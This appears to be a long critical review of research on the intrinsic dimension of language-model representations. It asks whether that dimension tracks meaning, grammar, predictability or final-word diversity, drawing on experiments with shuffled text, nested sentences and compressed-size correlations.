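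Coordination joins clauses of equal rank with "and", while subordination uses "that" to place each clause inside the one before it. The main experiment used four clauses, so the last subordinate clause is three levels deep. Centre-embedding separates a subject from its verb, which makes a sentence harder for people to process. In the last pair, the boy cannot have given birth, but either the friend or the mother could have.

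The coordinated and subordinated sentences have the same nouns and verbs in the same order and differ only in the word that joins the clauses. The final word is always one of 65 verbs, so each verb ends about 154 of the 10,000 sentences in a sample, and TwoNN is in the local regime for both sets. Replacing every "and" with "that" doesn't change the number of possible sentences and should barely affect the compressed file size. A difference in ID therefore cannot come from length, final-word diversity or implied dataset size.

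Right-branching and centre-embedded sentences are matched almost as well, since they contain the same words in a different order and end on the same verb. The attachment sentences are matched less well, because each pair shares its relative clause and ending but has different nouns. An unambiguous sentence needs a noun that rules out one reading, so the two sets may use different ranges of nouns, which could affect ID. The samples are also smaller, with 2,176 sentences each.

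In all six models, subordinated sentences have a higher ID than coordinated ones in the later layers. The two curves overlap at first and separate at or just before the layers where ID peaks for ordinary Wikipedia text, except in Qwen, where they separate considerably earlier. The gap is usually smaller with three clauses, and small or absent with two. This fits an effect of nesting, but it could also arise because three occurrences of "that" have a larger effect than one.

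Baroni and colleagues then removed the layers one at a time and checked whether the model still predicted the same next word. Removing a layer tended to change the prediction more often for subordinated sentences, and in four of the six models the effect was especially clear around the peak in dimension. So those layers matter for processing subordinated sentences. But the experiment does not show that their high dimension matters, because removing a layer removes everything it does.

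Centre-embedded sentences have a higher ID than right-branching ones in the layers before the peak. After the peak the difference disappears, and in four models the right-branching sentences end up with the higher ID. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this happens because a right-branching sentence ends inside its relative clause, so its last token is itself nested. They support this with sentences such as "The politicians that were waiting advised the potters", which have a lower ID than the centre-embedded ones and show no late rise. But these sentences also differ from the right-branching ones in their final word, which is a noun instead of a verb, and in their meaning, since the politicians are waiting instead of the potters.

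Ambiguous sentences tend to have a slightly higher intrinsic dimension than clear ones, but the difference isn't linked to any particular stage of processing. This is the weakest of the three results because the ambiguous and clear sentences also use different nouns.

The comparison between right-branching and centre-embedded sentences bears most directly on the disagreement with Lee and colleagues, because the two kinds of sentence mean the same thing apart from emphasis. If ID measured only sequence meaning, it should not distinguish them, but it does. Lee and colleagues could reply that the early layers have not yet composed a meaning, and that the two IDs converge at about the depth where Cheng, Doimo and colleagues locate this composition. The later reversal is harder to explain this way, since the meanings are still the same.

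ID may respond to meaning as well as structure. Baroni and colleagues also joined the clauses with "or", which changes the meaning of the coordinated sentences but not their structure. In every model except Pythia, the "or" sentences had a higher ID than the "and" sentences, though a lower one than the subordinated sentences. Baroni and colleagues suggest that "or" is semantically more complex because it introduces alternatives.

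### Predicting the ID of individual texts

Artificial pairs can test only a few contrasts at a time. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate ID for each of 2,000 excerpts from the Pile and tests which properties of an excerpt predict it. It compares each excerpt with a fixed set of 15,000 others and estimates the dimension of the region formed by the excerpt's 1,000 nearest neighbours. Every excerpt has at most 100 tokens and stops at the end of a sentence, so the last token is nearly always a punctuation mark. Final-word diversity can therefore have little effect on the results.

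Their main estimator, expected simplex skewness (ESS), works with angles. From the centre of the neighbourhood, it measures how close the directions to pairs of neighbours are to a right angle. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so wider angles indicate a higher dimension. This makes ESS a close relative of the participation ratio. If u and v are the directions to two randomly chosen neighbours, each scaled to length 1, then

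average of (u · v)² = 1/PR

where PR is the participation ratio of those directions, calculated without centring them again. ESS is thus close to a linear measure of a neighbourhood that contains one fifteenth of the reference set. Its average in the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B is 108, compared with 27 for the MLE, a closer relative of TwoNN.

Domenichelli and colleagues described each excerpt by 46 numbers. An automatic grammatical analysis supplied 43, including length, the shares of nouns and pronouns, and the depth of the sentence structure. The other three summarised how common the tokens were. They then trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict ID from these numbers. They scored it by R², the share of the variation in ID that it predicts in excerpts it was not trained on. R² is 0 if the forest does no better than guessing the average,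 and negative if it does worse. The middle layers gave the highest scores in all three models.

| Predictors, middle layer | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 | 0.505 | 0.547 | 0.439 |
| Without the three frequency measures | 0.504 | 0.547 | 0.439 |
| Without four surface features | 0.476 | 0.527 | 0.416 |
| Weighted counts of 46 frequent words | 0.274 | 0.323 | 0.258 |
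| Perplexity alone | −0.077 | 0.006 | −0.075 |

A grammatical profile predicts about half the variation in ID, roughly 1.7 times as much as the word counts do. With the MLE, the scores are only 0.24 to 0.27, although the middle layers still score highest. The strongest results are therefore for a measure quite different from the one Lee and colleagues and Baroni and colleagues used.

Removing the frequency measures makes almost no difference, which suggests that ID does not simply reflect how rare the words are. However, the remaining predictors include average word length and the share of proper nouns. Rare words tend to be long and are often names, so these predictors can supply much of the missing information, which weakens this evidence.

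Surface features matter most in the early layers, where the number of words in the excerpt is the best single predictor in all three models. In the middle layers, the best predictors are mostly word length and the shares of nouns, pronouns and grammatical subjects. Excerpts with many common nouns and long words have a low ID, while those with more pronouns, subjects and verbs tend to have a high one. For example, in Pythia's middle layer, a phrase about the levels of two antibiotics in blood plasma has an ID of 44, while a fan's remark about a band's new record has an ID of 187.

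This pattern fits poorly with the idea that ID measures how complex a text is for a reader, since most people would find the medical phrase harder. The depth of the sentence structure and the length of grammatical links are also not among the leading predictors, although nesting raised ID in the controlled pairs. Larger differences between ordinary texts could be hiding a real effect of nesting. Domenichelli and colleagues caution that their scores describe geometry, not the inherent complexity of language.

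Technical and narrative texts also differ in topic, genre and meaning. Domenichelli and colleagues suggest that technical passages form more regular neighbourhoods, while stories with several participants require the model to distinguish more kinds of context. Osman and colleagues also suspect that specialised texts form tighter clusters. If so, the ID of a medical text could depend on how many other medical texts the reference set contains. The word counts are a poor control for topic because they cover only 46 common words, most of which could appear in a text on any subject.

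Neither Domenichelli and colleagues nor Baroni and colleagues measured meaning directly. The share of pronouns is a grammatical feature, but it also indicates whether a text is about people. Grammar can therefore predict intrinsic dimension (ID) even if the model's geometry depends on the text's meaning. A direct test would require measuring meaning in each excerpt, for example by having people judge how many events and relations it describes, and then checking whether grammar still predicts ID among excerpts with similar scores.

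### Word classes

Two studies of individual words also link grammar with dimension. *Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry* (Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta, 2026) grouped the words of an English corpus by grammatical properties and measured the dimension of their representations in BERT and GPT-2, two older language models. Nouns, verbs and other content words had a higher dimension than short function words such as "of" and "the". So did verbs and other predicates with several words depending on them. But content words are also far more diverse than function words, so this comparison may have the same flaw as the comparison of nouns and prepositions that Osman and colleagues reversed.

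In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) tracked word classes through the layers of four models, using the neighbourhoods of words within single documents. The ID of determiners, pronouns and prepositions rose and fell earlier than that of content words. They suggest that the model first allows for the many structures a function word could enter, then settles on one. A simple classifier given only geometric measurements from all four models distinguished function words from content words with 88% accuracy, compared with 59% when they scrambled each word's measurements.

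However, repetition could help the classifier. A document may contain "the" dozens of times and most of its nouns only once or twice, so a function word is likely to have copies of itself nearby. The classifier could then use geometry to identify a word's class even if the geometry doesn't represent the word's grammatical role. Comparing function words with equally frequent content words from the same document would test this.

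### Predictability as a rival explanation

More complex sentences are usually less predictable, so ID could reflect predictability instead of complexity. Baroni and colleagues found that average surprisal, the natural logarithm of perplexity, was higher for the more complex set of sentences in every contrast and every model.

| Contrast | Increase in average surprisal across the six models |
|---|---|
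| Coordination to subordination | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| Right-branching to centre-embedding | 0.14 to 0.40 |
| Clear to ambiguous attachment | 0.02 to 0.11 |

In Llama, surprisal increases by 0.26 from coordination to subordination, which corresponds to a perplexity about 30% higher. The contrast with the clearest difference in ID also has the largest increase in surprisal, and the one with the weakest difference has the smallest. Baroni and colleagues treat the surprisal results as confirmation that the complex sentences are harder for the models. But the results also show that sentences with matching words differ in predictability, so these experiments cannot rule out predictability as the cause of the differences in ID.

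Predictability alone cannot explain the pattern, though. A sentence's average surprisal is the same at every layer, yet in four models the ID ranking of centre-embedded and right-branching sentences reverses with depth. An explanation based on predictability would have to account for why less predictable sentences have a higher ID in early layers and a lower one in later layers.

In natural text, Domenichelli and colleagues found moderate Spearman correlations between an excerpt's perplexity and its ID in the middle layers: 0.37 in Pythia, 0.49 in Qwen and 0.16 in Apertus. Surprisingly, given these correlations, perplexity alone gave R² values near or below zero. The method is probably part of the reason, since their trees could split the excerpts into groups as small as two, and with a single predictor, such small groups mostly reproduce chance variation.

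A simpler test supports this suspicion. Domenichelli and colleagues also trained forests to distinguish the fifth of excerpts with the highest ID from the fifth with the lowest. They scored the forests by the probability of ranking a random high-ID excerpt above a random low-ID one, which is 0.5 by chance. In the middle layers, forests given only perplexity scored 0.75 in Pythia, 0.85 in Qwen and 0.66 in Apertus. Perplexity therefore carries information about ID, despite its failure in the regression.

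Perplexity still falls well short of the grammatical profile, which scored at least 0.95 on the same test. Squaring the correlations between perplexity and ID gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in ID perplexity could account for, which is 14% in Pythia, 24% in Qwen and 3% in Apertus. In each model, this is less than half of what the profile predicts. Domenichelli and colleagues don't report a statistical model that combines perplexity with the profile, so it remains unclear how much of the profile's success depends on predictability.

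Average perplexity may also be the wrong measure of predictability here. It describes how surprising the excerpt's tokens were, but the model uses the last token's representation to predict what comes next. An excerpt full of surprising tokens can have an obvious continuation, and vice versa. Neither Domenichelli and colleagues nor Baroni and colleagues report the model's uncertainty about the token that follows the excerpt.

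The relation between ID and surprisal reverses when models are compared with each other. Across 15 combinations of model and corpus, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that a higher ID peak tends to go with lower surprisal, though the correlation of −0.46 narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.09). This is compatible with less predictable texts having higher ID within any single model, because a better model may both represent more features of every text and predict text more accurately.

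Shuffled text is the hardest case to explain by predictability alone, because shuffling makes text much harder to predict but lowers the ID of last-token representations. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) instead measures the ID of all the token representations within a single prompt. It reports that shuffling raises this ID, which also rises with the prompt's average surprisal in all four models studied. Predictability therefore fits the geometry within a text better than the geometry across texts. An explanation of the geometry across texts based on predictability would have to show why ID rises with surprisal among grammatical texts but falls when the grammar breaks down.

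## Whether the drop in dimension for shuffled text shows a loss of meaning

Lee and colleagues rely heavily on the fall in ID after shuffling to argue that ID reflects meaning. But shuffling changes at least five properties of the text besides its meaning. The table lists these changes and their likely effects on ID for the 17-word template with a coupling length c of 1.

| Property | Effect of shuffling | Likely effect on ID |
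|---|---|---|
| Sequence meaning | Most of it disappears | Lower, according to Lee and colleagues |
| Grammar | Disappears | Lower |
| Familiarity to the model | Falls | Probably lower |
| Predictability | Falls | None, or higher |
| Possible word orders | Rise from 1 to about 6 × 10¹³ | None, or higher |
| Different final words | Rise from 50 to about 650 | Lower |

The number of word orders cannot explain the drop, because the extra variety should raise ID if it has any effect. Seventeen words that include "the" three times have 17!/3! possible orders, so recording one of them takes about 46 bits. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) avoids this variety by applying one random order to every sentence of the same length. In the template, that would also limit the final words to a single list of 50.

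Predictability is also an unlikely cause. Grammatical texts that are harder to predict tend to have a higher ID, if the two are related at all. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* cites an earlier finding that, for OPT-6.7b, the correlation between a dataset's ID and its surprisal was 0.51 when ID was estimated with expected simplex skewness, but a non-significant 0.13 with TwoNN.

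The template sentences cast doubt on a subtler version of this explanation, that a model has little to predict from shuffled text and so stores less information at the last position. Every coherent sentence is complete at its last word, so a full stop is likely to come next in all of them, yet their ID is high. Shuffled sentences usually stop mid-phrase, and the words likely to follow "the" differ from those likely to follow "feeds", so the predictions probably vary more after shuffling even though ID falls.

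The loss of grammar is a stronger candidate for explaining the drop. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* uses sentence pairs to show that changing the structure can shift ID even when the meaning stays almost the same. Shuffling removes grammatical structure, which could lower ID by itself.

Unfamiliarity could also explain the drop. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues found that passages from novels had a lower ID than passages from Wikipedia or the Pile in all five of their models. They suggest that the novels, which were entirely in lower case, may have been less like the models' training data. The passages were meaningful, so if this is right, unfamiliar text can have a lower ID without any loss of meaning. But novels also differ from encyclopedia articles in vocabulary and subject, which might account for the difference instead.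 And the template sentences at c = 1 are almost certainly absent from the training corpus, yet they have the highest ID of all the template datasets. For unfamiliarity to explain the drop in shuffled text, it would have to lower ID mainly when it affects word order.

### The final word

The last item in the table does not depend on how a model understands text. Only the 50 occupations can end a coherent sentence, but after shuffling, each of the 17 words is equally likely to come last. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Osman and colleagues calculate how shuffling changes the final words, but the numbers can be worked out from the printed template, which has 13 open slots, three uses of "the" and one of "then".

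| Final word | Different words | Texts per word | Total texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent: an occupation | 50 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Shuffled: a word from an open slot | about 650 | about 12 | 7,647 |
| Shuffled: "the" | 1 | 1,765 | 1,765 |
| Shuffled: "then" | 1 | 588 | 588 |

Even with 12 texts per word, both neighbours that TwoNN uses can share the point's final word, so the shuffled datasets are in the local regime, like the coherent ones. Osman and colleagues found that ID in this regime falls as the number of final words rises. Shuffling raises that number, so it should lower ID even if the loss of meaning has no effect.

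The results of Osman and colleagues also give a rough idea of the size of this change. They found that ID depends mainly on the ratio k/m, where k is the neighbourhood size and m is the number of texts per final word. TwoNN uses k = 2, so the ratio is 0.01 for the coherent sentences and about 0.17 for the shuffled ones that end on a word from an open slot. At k = 16, datasets with about 6 and 106 different final words would have the same ratios. Shuffling the template sentences is therefore comparable to increasing the number of final nouns in a dataset from six to about a hundred. Osman and colleagues tested datasets with 1, 25 and 100 nouns at k = 16, so this comparison falls within the range of ratios they studied.

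But they tested nothing below k = 16, and noise most affects the distances that TwoNN uses. The pattern may be weaker at k = 2, where no one has measured the size of the effect. They also tested only ordinary text, so the calculation assumes that shuffled texts cluster by final word too. This seems likely, since a scrambled context gives a model less information for separating two uses of the same word.

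Almost a quarter of the shuffled texts end on "the" or "then", and these should have the opposite effect. Both words end far more than 200 texts, and in the local regime larger groups have a higher ID. They have less influence than their numbers suggest, however, because the maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN averages ln μ, whose expected value is 1/ID. For several groups of texts, the combined estimate is therefore

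1/ID = Σ (share of texts in group g) / ID_g

The estimate for the whole dataset gives more weight to low IDs than an ordinary average does. For example, if the texts that end on "the" or "then" had an ID of 40 and all the others had an ID of 15, the estimate would be about 18, compared with an ordinary average of 21.

Two details of the sentences add uncertainty. First, the last token of a long word may be only its ending, and 17 of the 50 occupations that end the coherent sentences end in "-ologist". If a model splits many of these words so that they share a final token, the coherent dataset would have fewer than 50 different final tokens, which would make the contrast with shuffled text larger. Second, Lee and colleagues print a full stop after some templates but not others. If every text ended on a full stop that stayed in place during shuffling, all the final tokens would be identical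 and the calculation would not apply.

### Shuffled natural text

The best argument against the final-word explanation is that shuffling natural text also lowers the dimension, even though the final words of the shuffled and ordinary sequences are better matched there. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues shuffled all the words in a corpus and then took 20-word sequences from the result. Their ordinary sequences could also end at any word.

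If a sequence can end anywhere, its chance of ending on a given word is about equal to that word's frequency in the corpus. Shuffling doesn't change word frequencies, so ordinary and shuffled sequences should have nearly the same final-word diversity. But the ID of shuffled text stayed low at every layer, without the peak in the middle layers that ordinary text produced. This held on average for all five models, so final words cannot fully explain the drop.

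Cheng, Doimo and colleagues chose k separately for ordinary and shuffled text, which complicates the comparison. The values differed in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and corpus, and for Llama on novels, k was four times as large for the shuffled text. This might affect the estimates, since common final words can be in the local regime at a small k and the global regime at a large one. But for OPT and Pythia on novels, k was the same for both versions, and Cheng, Doimo and colleagues report that the peak was still significantly higher for ordinary passages than for shuffled ones.

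Shuffling words across a whole corpus also destroys more than shuffling them within each sentence. Twenty words from random places in Wikipedia have no common topic, while a shuffled template sentence still contains words about one topic. The drop in dimension for natural text could therefore come partly from the loss of topics.

A smaller experiment by Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts*, avoids this problem. They took a 20-token stretch from each of 2,244 documents in the Pile and shuffled the tokens within it, so each shuffled text had exactly the same tokens as its original. Each stretch began at the same position regardless of where sentences ended, so the final tokens should again be similar on average. Last-token ID in Llama-3-8B still had a lower peak after shuffling.

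The sample is small for this kind of estimate. Shuffling tokens also breaks up longer words, so it can destroy word meanings as well as the meaning of the text. But the result agrees with the one from whole corpora, and neither experiment has the large change in final words that affects the template sentences. Together, the two results make it likely that a real drop remains once final words are matched. It is still unknown how much of the drop in the template sentences is real.

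Viswanathan and colleagues also plotted the ordinary and shuffled last-token representations together with t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional points in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbours close. The two sets of points occupied separate regions. The model therefore represents shuffled text as a different kind of input, as one would expect if unfamiliarity plays a part.

### Longer sentences

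Lee and colleagues' other argument for meaning is that shuffling barely changes ID in five-word sentences and changes it more as sentences get longer.

The template gives a good reason to expect longer sentences to lose more meaning when shuffled. Shuffling "The nurse walks the dog" might produce "walks dog the nurse the", but the sentence is still easy to reconstruct because nurses normally walk dogs, not the other way around. A 17-word sentence has two people, an animal and eight adjectives. After shuffling, a reader may no longer know which person is reliable, or whether the otter or the linguist is tiny.

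However, the final words of the shuffled texts also become more diverse as sentences get longer. If a sentence has L words, each open slot comes last in 1/L of the shuffled texts. With 10,000 texts and 50 words per slot, each of these words ends 200/L texts. The figures for all five lengths follow.

| Sentence length | Coherent texts per final word | Shuffled texts per open-slot word | Shuffled texts ending on "the" |
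|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 8 | 200 | 25 | 2,500 |
| 11 | 200 | 18 | 1,818 |
| 15 | 200 | 13 | 2,000 |
| 17 | 200 | 12 | 1,765 |

As sentences get longer, each open-slot word is the last word of fewer shuffled texts, and the share of texts ending in "the" falls from 40% to 18%. Both changes should lower the ID of shuffled text relative to coherent text. We would therefore expect the difference to grow whether the cause is a loss of meaning, a loss of grammar or a change in final words.

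The five-word sentences are more informative, because shuffling already reduces the number of texts per open-slot word from 200 to 40. If final words were the main cause of the drop, these sentences should show some of it, unless the 4,000 texts ending on "the" cancel it out. They show no clear drop, which is modest evidence against the final-word explanation.

Most models seem to have had a slightly higher ID for the shuffled five-word sentences, which conflicts with Lee and colleagues' statement that shuffling collapses ID at every length. They report the rank correlation between ID and compressed file size at each length. They could not vary c in such short sentences, so they had only two datasets, one coherent and one shuffled, and the correlation could only be 1 or −1. It was 1 in six of the nine models, meaning that the shuffled text, which compresses less well, also had the higher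 ID.

Duplicate sentences may be hiding a real drop in the five-word comparison, since they would lower the dimension estimate for the coherent text. The comparison therefore can't show exactly where the effect of shuffling begins.

### How much meaning shuffling removes

Lee and colleagues say that shuffling removes the meaning of the whole sequence. But models can still recover some information from shuffled text. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested whether models could extract answers from altered versions of written reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The models scored between 62% and 90% when the words were in random order, and less than 3% when random words replaced the originals. Models trained only to predict text, as Pythia was, also performed well on shuffled words.

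This shows that shuffled words carry much more usable information than random ones, so shuffled text is a poor example of text without meaning. It does not show that the models understood the shuffled sentences, because written reasoning often includes the answer, and a model can pick out a number without identifying who did what to whom.

*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence that a model loses something at the sentence level when text is shuffled. The study measures how closely two models match in which sentences they represent as similar. When both models received the same 750 intact sentences, the agreement score was 0.47. The score fell only to 0.44 when one model received paraphrases, but to 0.22 when that model received the sentences with their words scrambled. Lists of words gave almost the same score,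 0.21.

In the first layer, scrambled sentences scored nearly as well as intact ones and better than paraphrases. In deeper layers, paraphrases came closer to the intact sentences, while scrambled ones fell further behind through the middle layers. Early layers therefore seem to represent mainly which words are present, while later layers seem to depend more on their arrangement. This fits Lee and colleagues' account of composition.

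The study does not separate meaning from grammar, because a paraphrase is grammatical as well as similar in meaning to the original. It also does not measure dimension. Scrambling sentences could disrupt the similarities between texts without reducing the number of directions in which their representations vary.

A model can also fail to extract the meaning of a meaningful text, such as a clear sentence in a language that was rare in its training data. Lee and colleagues define the loss of meaning as a property of the text, but ID can only reflect how the model processes the text. If shuffled text has a low ID because the model fails to combine the words, the cause could be missing meaning, missing grammar or an unfamiliar order. The drop is absent in the earliest checkpoints, but this doesn't identify the cause, since a model learns about meaning, grammar and word order during training.

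The results support a narrower conclusion than the one Lee and colleagues draw. In natural text, the intrinsic dimension of last-token representations depends on information that a trained model gets from ordered words and mostly does not get from shuffled ones. That information probably includes the meaning of the sequence, but shuffling alone cannot show how much of it is meaning.

### Tokens inside a single text

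Within a single text, shuffling has the opposite effect and raises the ID. For each of the same 2,244 documents, Viswanathan and colleagues measured the ID of the cloud formed by the first 1,024 tokens.

They varied the amount of shuffling by cutting a document into equal blocks and rearranging the blocks. Block sizes ranged from 256 tokens, which leaves most sentences intact, down to one token. In an example document, the peak in ID rose steadily as the blocks got smaller. Averaged over all the documents, complete shuffling also raised the peak. The result held for two other estimators and for sample documents in Mistral and Pythia.

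Shuffling a document does not change its set of tokens, and every token contributes a point to the cloud, so a change in final words cannot explain the rise.

The difference between the two kinds of cloud is easier to see in a simplified model. Suppose that the representation of token t in text i is the sum of two parts,

h(i, t) = a(i, t) + s(i)

where a(i, t) depends on the token and the words near it, and s(i) summarises the whole text. The difference between two tokens of the same text is then

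h(i, t) − h(i, u) = a(i, t) − a(i, u)

The summary s(i) cancels out. It moves the whole cloud without changing any distance within it, so it has no effect on ID. Between the last tokens of two different texts, the difference is

h(i, last) − h(j, last) = [a(i, last) − a(j, last)] + [s(i) − s(j)]

The summaries remain here, and they can raise ID if they vary in many ways. Shuffling could make the summaries less varied, which would lower ID across texts. By putting unrelated words next to each other, it could also make the local parts more varied and raise ID within a text. In this model, one change to a text can therefore move the two measurements in opposite directions. Real representations are not simple sums, however, and the first tokens of a text cannot reflect a summary of later words.

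Viswanathan and colleagues explain the difference by shared meaning, but they do so inconsistently. They say ID is around 10 within a coherent document because its tokens have related meanings, and around 40 across documents because their last tokens have little in common. By this reasoning, shuffling should raise ID across documents too, because it leaves the last tokens with even less in common. But they attribute the drop in ID across shuffled documents to this same loss of shared meaning.

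Predictability explains the measurements within a text better. In OPT, the correlation between a document's average surprisal and the ID of its tokens is 0.69 with TwoNN, far higher than the 0.13 for last tokens across datasets. Viswanathan and colleagues support the link with a small calculation. Suppose a model distributes probability among K possible next tokens and all such distributions are equally likely. The average entropy, or uncertainty, of its predictions is then

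(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K) − 1

If a model's predictions were spread evenly over all probability distributions on K tokens, their average entropy would be 1.9 nats for K = 10 and 4.2 nats for K = 100. Predictions that can vary in more directions would therefore be more uncertain on average. Real predictions are not spread this evenly, but in the last layer of Llama, the correlation between average entropy and the logarithm of the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the model's output scores is 0.6.

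In another experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues kept the word order of Wikipedia passages but replaced between 10% and 100% of the words with random ones. Replacing just 10% raised the ID within a passage, and the increase mostly levelled off once they had replaced about half the words. They argue that replacement disrupts meaning but leaves the grammatical structure intact. It is doubtful that the structure stays intact, since a random word is often a different part of speech from the one it replaces, and at 100% none of the original words remain. Replacement also removes repeated words, so the passage contains more distinct words, which could raise ID by itself.

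Shuffling can therefore raise ID within a text while lowering it across texts, so the two measurements are not interchangeable. Someone using ID to detect scrambled writing would have to look for high values among the representations of one document's tokens, but low values among the representations of many documents' last tokens.

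## Whether compressed text size tells the two measures apart

Across texts, shuffling lowers ID but raises linear dimension, d. Lee and colleagues attribute this rise to the greater variety of the shuffled strings. Their main evidence is that d closely follows a dataset's gzip-compressed size, while ID does not. Compressed size does not depend on any model, so a clear result would be valuable. But each correlation in their main table comes from just eight datasets, a coherent one and a shuffled one at each of four coupling lengths.

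### Eight datasets in two groups

For eight datasets without ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − S/84

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each dataset's two ranks.

Suppose ID rises perfectly with compressed size within the coherent datasets and within the shuffled ones. Suppose too that every shuffled dataset has a larger compressed size and a lower ID than every coherent one.

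| Dataset | Rank by compressed size | Rank by ID | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, c = 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Coherent, c = 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Coherent, c = 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Coherent, c = 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Shuffled, c = 4 | 5 | 1 | −4 |
| Shuffled, c = 3 | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| Shuffled, c = 2 | 7 | 3 | −4 |
| Shuffled, c = 1 | 8 | 4 | −4 |

All the differences are 4 or −4, so S is 128 and ρ is −0.52. The overall correlation is negative even though ID rises with compressed size within each group, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

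The real data resemble this example, because ID rises as c falls in both coherent and shuffled text. The two groups probably overlap a little, which brings ρ closer to zero. ρ is −0.36 if the coherent dataset at c = 4 has a lower ID than one of the shuffled datasets, −0.21 if it has a lower ID than two, and −0.10 if it has a lower ID than three. If shuffling lowers ID at every coupling length and every shuffled file is larger than every coherent one, ρ can be at most 0.29.

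In the main table, ρ for ID is between −0.20 and 0.05 in the Pythia models, −0.36 in Llama-3-8B and 0.00 in Mistral-7B. All of these values could occur even if ID followed compressed size perfectly within each group, so they are poor evidence that ID is unrelated to the variety of word strings.

The high correlations for d add little to what the experiments already showed. Both compressed size and d rise when c falls and when the words are shuffled, and any measure that follows the same pattern as compressed size will have a correlation with it close to 1. The contrast between d and ID in the table therefore comes from the opposite effects of shuffling on the two measures, and shuffling changes grammar, familiarity and final words as well as compressed size.

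With only eight datasets, a moderate relationship is also hard to detect. A correlation must reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Lee and colleagues mark the correlations for d, 0.47 in Pythia-70m and −0.50 in Pythia-160m, as significant at the 10% level, but correlations of that size across eight datasets have p-values of about 0.2.

### Sentences of different lengths

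A wider comparison in the appendix pools datasets with sentences of 5 to 17 words. There, the correlation with compressed size is between 0.5 and 0.6 for ID and at least 0.9 for d. So ID is related to compressed size when sentence length varies, but less closely than d is.

Longer sentences make larger files, and both ID and d rise with sentence length. This is compatible with the view that ID reflects meaning, because a longer coherent sentence also has more meaning. But it implies that the lack of correlation in the main table depends on which datasets are ranked and is not a general property of ID.

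The appendix also gives separate correlations for each sentence length. The main table uses 17-word sentences, so the appendix's values for that length should match it, but some are very different.

| Model and measure | Main table | Appendix, 17 words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, d | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| Pythia-6.9b, ID | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The main table and the appendix may differ because they average over layers in different ways. For eight datasets without ties, the sum of squared rank differences is always even, so Spearman's ρ can take only certain values, which include 0.98 and 0.48 after rounding but not 0.47 or 0.01. The main table therefore probably averages correlations calculated separately for each layer, while the appendix may average the dimensions first and then calculate one correlation. If so, the averaging method alone determines whether ID in Pythia-6.9b appears unrelated or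 moderately related to compressed size.

The value of 0.48 is also above the maximum of 0.29 derived earlier. So in that model, either shuffling did not lower the average ID at every coupling length, or some shuffled files were smaller than some coherent ones.

### What the 99% cutoff counts

The correlations for d depend on defining linear dimension as the number of directions that hold 99% of the variance. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses effective rank and the rate at which the eigenvalues decay, measured in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters.

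The choice matters most when there are many weak directions. Suppose a cloud has 4,096 directions and the variance along the i-th is proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means faster decay.

| Measure | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% cutoff | about 690 | 13 |
| 90% cutoff | about 1,680 | 48 |
| 99% cutoff | about 3,750 | about 1,230 |
| 99.9% cutoff | about 4,060 | about 3,500 |
| Participation ratio | 48 | 5.5 |

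When α is 1.5, raising the cutoff from 90% to 99% makes d about 26 times as large. The roughly 1,200 added directions together account for only 9% of the variance.

The Pythia representations appear to have a similarly long tail of weak directions. Lee and colleagues set aside the participation ratio because it was lower than ID, and it covered only 60 to 80% of the variance. (Some captions in their appendix say it was higher, but only a lower value would conflict with the expected order.) Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, give 70 to 80% as typical coverage for the participation ratio. In Pythia, then, at most a few dozen directions hold well over half the variance, while d is often above a thousand, so nearly all the directions that d counts are weak.

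A simple model shows how sensitive this makes d. Suppose a few strong directions hold most of the variance, and a share b is spread evenly over all D directions as a faint background. The 99% cutoff leaves out 1% of the variance, which is a fraction 0.01/b of the background, so

d ≈ (1 − 0.01/b) · D

If the background holds 2% of the variance, d is about half of D. If that share is the same in models of every size, d will grow in proportion to D, as it does in Pythia. On coherent sentences with c = 1, d grows by 0.46 per coordinate, which corresponds to a background of 1.9%. On the shuffled version, it grows by 0.62, which corresponds to 2.7%. Shuffling could therefore have its entire effect on d, about 670 directions in a model with 4,096 coordinates, by raising the background by less than one percentage point.

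Real eigenvalues decline gradually and do not form an even background, so these percentages are only illustrative. But they show that d can change greatly while the main directions of variance hardly change. More varied strings could enlarge the background, and so could anything else that adds a little variance in many directions.

### Outsized coordinates in small models

Pythia-160m has the opposite problem, because its outsized coordinates, or rogue dimensions, bring d below 50 for shuffled text in the middle layers. If one of the 768 coordinates in each vector had a standard deviation 267 times that of the others, and all were independent, d would be 48 at the 99% cutoff and 696 at 99.9%.

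This reverses the usual effect of shuffling on d. If every shuffled dataset had a lower d than every coherent one, but d still rose as c fell within each group, ρ would be −0.52, as in the earlier example for ID. The reported value for d in Pythia-160m is −0.50. Lee and colleagues treat this model as an outlier, which is reasonable given the cause. However, the same pattern of ranks gives a correlation near −0.5 for either measure, and for ID they interpret a weak or negative correlation as evidence of what ID represents.

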